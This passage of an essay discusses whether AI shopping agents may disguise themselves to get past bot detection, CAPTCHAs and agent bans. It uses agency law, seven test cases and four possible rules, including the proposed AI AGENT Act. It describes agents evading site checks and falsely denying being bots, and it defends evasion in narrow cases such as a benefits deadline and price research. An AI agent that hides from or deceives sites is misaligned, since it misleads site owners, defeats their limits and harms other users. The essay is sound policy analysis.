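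The meaning of ticking an "I am human" box can also change. If a shop welcomes agents but never removed the box, and its staff know that customers' agents tick it, the tick misleads nobody. Similarly, few companies believe that everyone who ticks "I have read the terms" has read them. Acme can't rely on such an understanding at a shop that has told it to stay out.

The News/Media Alliance goes further and treats a bot's misrepresentation at a login or paywall as a form of hacking. It asked the appeals court to rule that a bot lacks authorised access if it doesn't identify itself where a site expressly requires this, but the court decided the case on other grounds. The publishers did accept that reading public pages doesn't in itself break computer-access law.

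### Undisclosed principals

Agency law has long distinguished silence from lying. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control.

Suppose a property developer wants a plot of land and sends an agent to buy it in the agent's own name, so that the seller won't raise the price. The developer is then an "undisclosed principal". *Agency Law and Contract Formation* (2001) explains that the contract is normally valid and binds the developer, even though the seller didn't know that the agent was acting for anyone. The agent is personally bound too, which protects the seller, who was relying on the agent to pay.

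Under American law, however, the seller can cancel the contract if the agent falsely denies buying for someone else, knowing that the seller would refuse to deal with the developer.

By analogy, an unlabelled agent may buy the running shoes. But if the shop bans agents and the agent denies being one, the shop has good grounds to cancel the order. This matches the common intuition that lying is worse than staying silent. The analogy is imperfect in two ways, however.

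First, the hidden party is different. The landowner knows the agent but not the principal. The shop knows the principal, because the order comes through the customer's account, but doesn't know that an agent is involved. This helps the customer's case, since the shop knows whose card and address it is relying on.

Second, the rule is fair to sellers partly because a human agent, unlike software, can be held to the contract. *AI Agents and the Law* describes a related "disclosure problem", in which computer scientists usually consider the user and the agent but not third parties such as the shop. If Acme wants the freedom the law gives silent agents, it should also accept the responsibility, for example by paying for the return when its agent orders size 24.

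### Convenience, conditions and scale

The user's convenience is usually a weak reason for deceiving someone else. A customer who can't send an agent to the shoe shop can spend ten minutes ordering by hand, or shop elsewhere. Rescorla argues that the benefit is larger than it seems, because agents could give ordinary people the kind of personal assistant that only executives have now. But the value of having an assistant doesn't make it acceptable for the assistant to make false claims. A human assistant who phones a restaurant may book a table without saying who they work for, but shouldn't claim to be the boss.

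It is easier to dispute a particular condition than a site owner's general right to set conditions. A shop may ask people to leave their dogs outside, but turning away guide dogs would be wrong, and in many countries illegal. The News/Media Alliance says that users can use agents once the agent's operator has reached an agreement with the site. That works for Meta and Walmart, but a volunteer who maintains an open-source agent can't negotiate with thousands of shops. An unfair condition is a reason to challenge the site openly, but it is a reason to break the condition secretly only if obeying would seriously harm the user and an open challenge would come too late.

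Defenders of evasion can reasonably reply to the argument about scale that a shop receiving too many requests should limit them, and that a single agent opening a dozen pages is no burden. But a shop can enforce a limit only if it can tell whose requests it is counting. If it allows each operator 10,000 requests an hour and Acme's agents look like unrelated customers, the limit has no effect on Acme. Evasion therefore defeats a moderate rule as well as a ban, and leaves the shop with fewer alternatives to banning agents completely.

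Disguised agents also lead sites to challenge more people. Some shops did start this by refusing honest agents, as Acme may say, but the people who have to solve the extra CAPTCHAs had no part in that.

### What the user risks

The customer can lose more from evasion than the operator does. A shop that discovers the evasion may close the customer's account, erasing their order history and any store credit. Banks have warned customers that they may have to bear losses caused by their agents, and a bank is unlikely to be more generous if the agent was evading detection.

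An arrangement that conceals the agent can also leave the customer less protected. Kaba writes that in 2024 Perplexity placed customers' Amazon orders through a few accounts that Perplexity managed, which risked making it hard for those customers to return their purchases.

People may choose to risk their own accounts, but only if they know the risks. An operator that hides its agent from a shop's bot detection without telling the user has made that choice for them. The user's consent would resolve that problem, but it wouldn't permit anyone to deceive the shop.

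### Seven test cases

The strongest case for letting an agent pass a check is a blind customer stopped by a CAPTCHA. The puzzle is meant to check whether a person is present, but it tests eyesight, so it blocks her even though she is there. Few people would object if she asked a sighted friend to solve it. If an agent solves it while she directs the purchase herself, the shop correctly concludes that a person is making the order.

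The objection to letting a blind customer's agent evade detection is that the shop can't distinguish it from anyone else's, so a general permission for blind users' agents would let every agent through. She could prove her disability to the shop, but she shouldn't have to. The shop is mainly at fault, because it could offer a check that doesn't depend on sight. Until it does, she has a much better excuse than a customer who only wants to save time.

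**A false positive at a shop that welcomes agents.** A detector update has blocked Acme by mistake and the shop is losing sales, so evasion seems to give the owner what they want. But Acme sees only the block, not why it happened, and has a financial interest in believing it is accidental. Even if Acme were right about this 80% of the time, one in five of its evasions would override a deliberate refusal. A shop that welcomes agents will probably fix the problem when Acme reports it, so Acme has little need to evade detection.

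**A dominant platform that bars rivals.** The competition argument is strongest against a platform that sells nearly everything and runs its own shopping assistant. Customers can't easily avoid such a platform, and its ban protects its advertising as well as its users. But the operator that decides to evade the ban is a competitor that stands to gain from doing so. Evasion also lets in the least scrupulous rival while honest ones stay shut out. Customers can still buy by hand, so they lose little by waiting for a court or regulator to act. The competition argument is therefore a strong reason to change the law but only a weak reason to evade detection.

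Suppose 100,000 fans each want one of the 20,000 tickets in a limited sale, so everyone has a 20% chance. If 10,000 of them use disguised agents fast enough to get a ticket every time, the other 90,000 compete for the remaining 10,000 tickets, and their chance falls to about 11%. Even a real fan, rather than a scalper, who buys a single ticket this way takes it from someone who followed the rules, so good intentions don't excuse the evasion. If every fan used an agent, each would again have a 20% chance.

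A customer has a stronger claim to reach the money in their own bank account than to buy from a particular shop. But the checks a disguised agent would have to defeat exist to protect that customer. Software disguised as the account holder would be just as useful to a thief with a stolen password, so an operator that develops it puts other customers at risk. EU rules gave budgeting apps a right of access and required them to identify themselves, which shows that customers can get what they need without disguise.

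Suppose someone has until midnight to renew a housing benefit, can't manage the form alone, and finds that the website blocks their agent. They can't take their claim to a competitor, and missing the deadline could cost them a month's rent. Housing benefit is also an essential public service, so the state owes them access in a way that a shop doesn't. If no telephone line or office can help in time, it seems defensible for the agent to fill in the form without announcing itself.

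Such forms usually end with a declaration that the details are correct. The claimant should still make this declaration personally, because a mistake by the agent could look like fraud. The excuse doesn't cover booking scarce appointments, because one person's agent takes a slot from someone else, as in the ticket sale.

A researcher checking whether a shop charges people different prices can't use a labelled agent, because the shop could show it a special price. EFF describes how ProPublica's journalists simulated an ordinary Amazon shopper with a program and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many customers. In a study of Airbnb, automated browsers sent enquiries to hosts, who were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than identical guests with distinctively white names. EFF notes that researchers often create several testing accounts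 for such work.

This deception by researchers serves the public, and honest methods can't produce the same evidence. But it took up the time of Airbnb hosts, who answered guests who didn't exist, and a commercial scraper could falsely claim to be doing research. The justification is therefore strongest for a study that makes few requests, buys nothing scarce, and publishes its methods. It doesn't extend to a shopping agent that hides to avoid a ban, because that agent serves a customer and not the public.

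### Four middle positions

Most people who have thought about the subject would reject both a general right to hide and a duty to announce every agent everywhere. Four rules lie between these:

- **Never lie:** an agent needn't volunteer what it is, but mustn't make a false statement.
- **Identify when asked:** an agent may stay silent until a site asks, and must then answer truthfully.
- **Hand the check back:** the agent stops at any test for humans and lets the user complete it.
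- **Paired duties:** agents must identify themselves, and in return sites mustn't block them arbitrarily.

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each rule handles the test cases.

| Case | Never lie | Identify when asked | Hand the check back | Paired duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind customer | Mixed | Mixed | Badly | Well |
| False positive | Mixed | Well | Well | Well |
| Dominant platform | Mixed | Badly | Badly | Well |
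| Ticket sale | Badly | Well | Badly | Mixed |
| Bank account | Badly | Mixed | Well | Well |
| Public service | Well | Badly | Mixed | Mixed |
| Price researcher | Mixed | Badly | Badly | Badly |

A rule against lying is easy to state and fits the line agency law draws, but an agent can often do harm by staying silent. A ticket-buying agent can beat every human buyer without making a false statement, and an agent that uses a customer's password without identifying itself leaves the bank unable to tell it from a thief. The rule also does little about disguises that involve no statement, such as altering an agent after a site blocks it. To cover these, the rule would have to prohibit misleading conduct as well as false statements, and people would disagree about what counts as misleading.

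Requiring agents to identify themselves when asked would protect the ticket seller and the bank. But asking takes a site almost no effort, so every site could ask every visitor, and agents would end up having to identify themselves everywhere. A dominant platform could then use the answers to block its rivals. The benefits claimant would lose their agent just when they needed it, and the price researcher would have to give up.

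Handing the check back to the user is the most practical rule for an operator to adopt today, because it needs no new law and no cooperation from sites. Anthropic says Claude already does this. The rule works well at a bank, where the customer should be present anyway. It doesn't help the blind customer at all, because the check is the one task she can't do. At a ticket sale, a fan could still solve the puzzle and let the agent do the rest at machine speed. The rule also doesn't help with a flat ban, like the dominant platform's, because there is no check for the user to complete.

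Paired duties deal with the main weakness of the other rules, which is that honest agents may get nothing in return for their honesty. Sen. Mark Warner (2026) announced a bill along these lines, the AI AGENT Act, on 21 July. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) divides it into four parts:

- Large platforms must let users delegate their access rights to AI agents.
- They must also make it technically possible for registered agents to work there.
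- Agents have duties on data use, privacy and cybersecurity, similar to those of a trustee, which users can't waive.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, keeps a register of agent providers.

Sen. Mark Warner's one-page outline of the draft adds a matching duty for agents, which must make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation. His explanatory notes say large platforms would have to admit other companies' agents on "fair, reasonable, and non-discriminatory terms". An agent would need the user's specific consent to pass its authority to another agent, and the user could withdraw that consent. The FTC could remove a provider from the register for repeated violations.

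Under such a law, Amazon would know which agents were in its shop but couldn't exclude them merely because they ignored its ads. The law's effect would depend heavily on which conditions counted as fair. A ticket seller should be able to impose the same purchase limit on agents and people, but it might also want to keep agents out of the first hour of a sale. A bank would want extra confirmation before an agent moved money. Regulators would have to decide many such questions, and a platform could use each one to delay complying.

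The bill's focus on large platforms also leaves gaps. A small shop could still refuse agents for any reason, though this matters less because its customers can shop elsewhere. A benefits office may not count as an online platform, even though its users have no alternative. The bill, S. 5051, will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Warner would then have to reintroduce it.

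Paired duties serve the price researcher badly because guaranteed admission doesn't help someone who needs to go unrecognised. The platform could admit the labelled agent on fair terms and still show it a price that no ordinary customer gets. Researchers would need a separate exemption. ACLU and Knight Institute mention that the Knight Institute has proposed one to Congress, a legal safe harbour for research that protects privacy and serves the public interest. To keep out scrapers that pose as researchers, such an exemption could require researchers to file their plan with a university or regulator beforehand and tell the site afterwards what they did.
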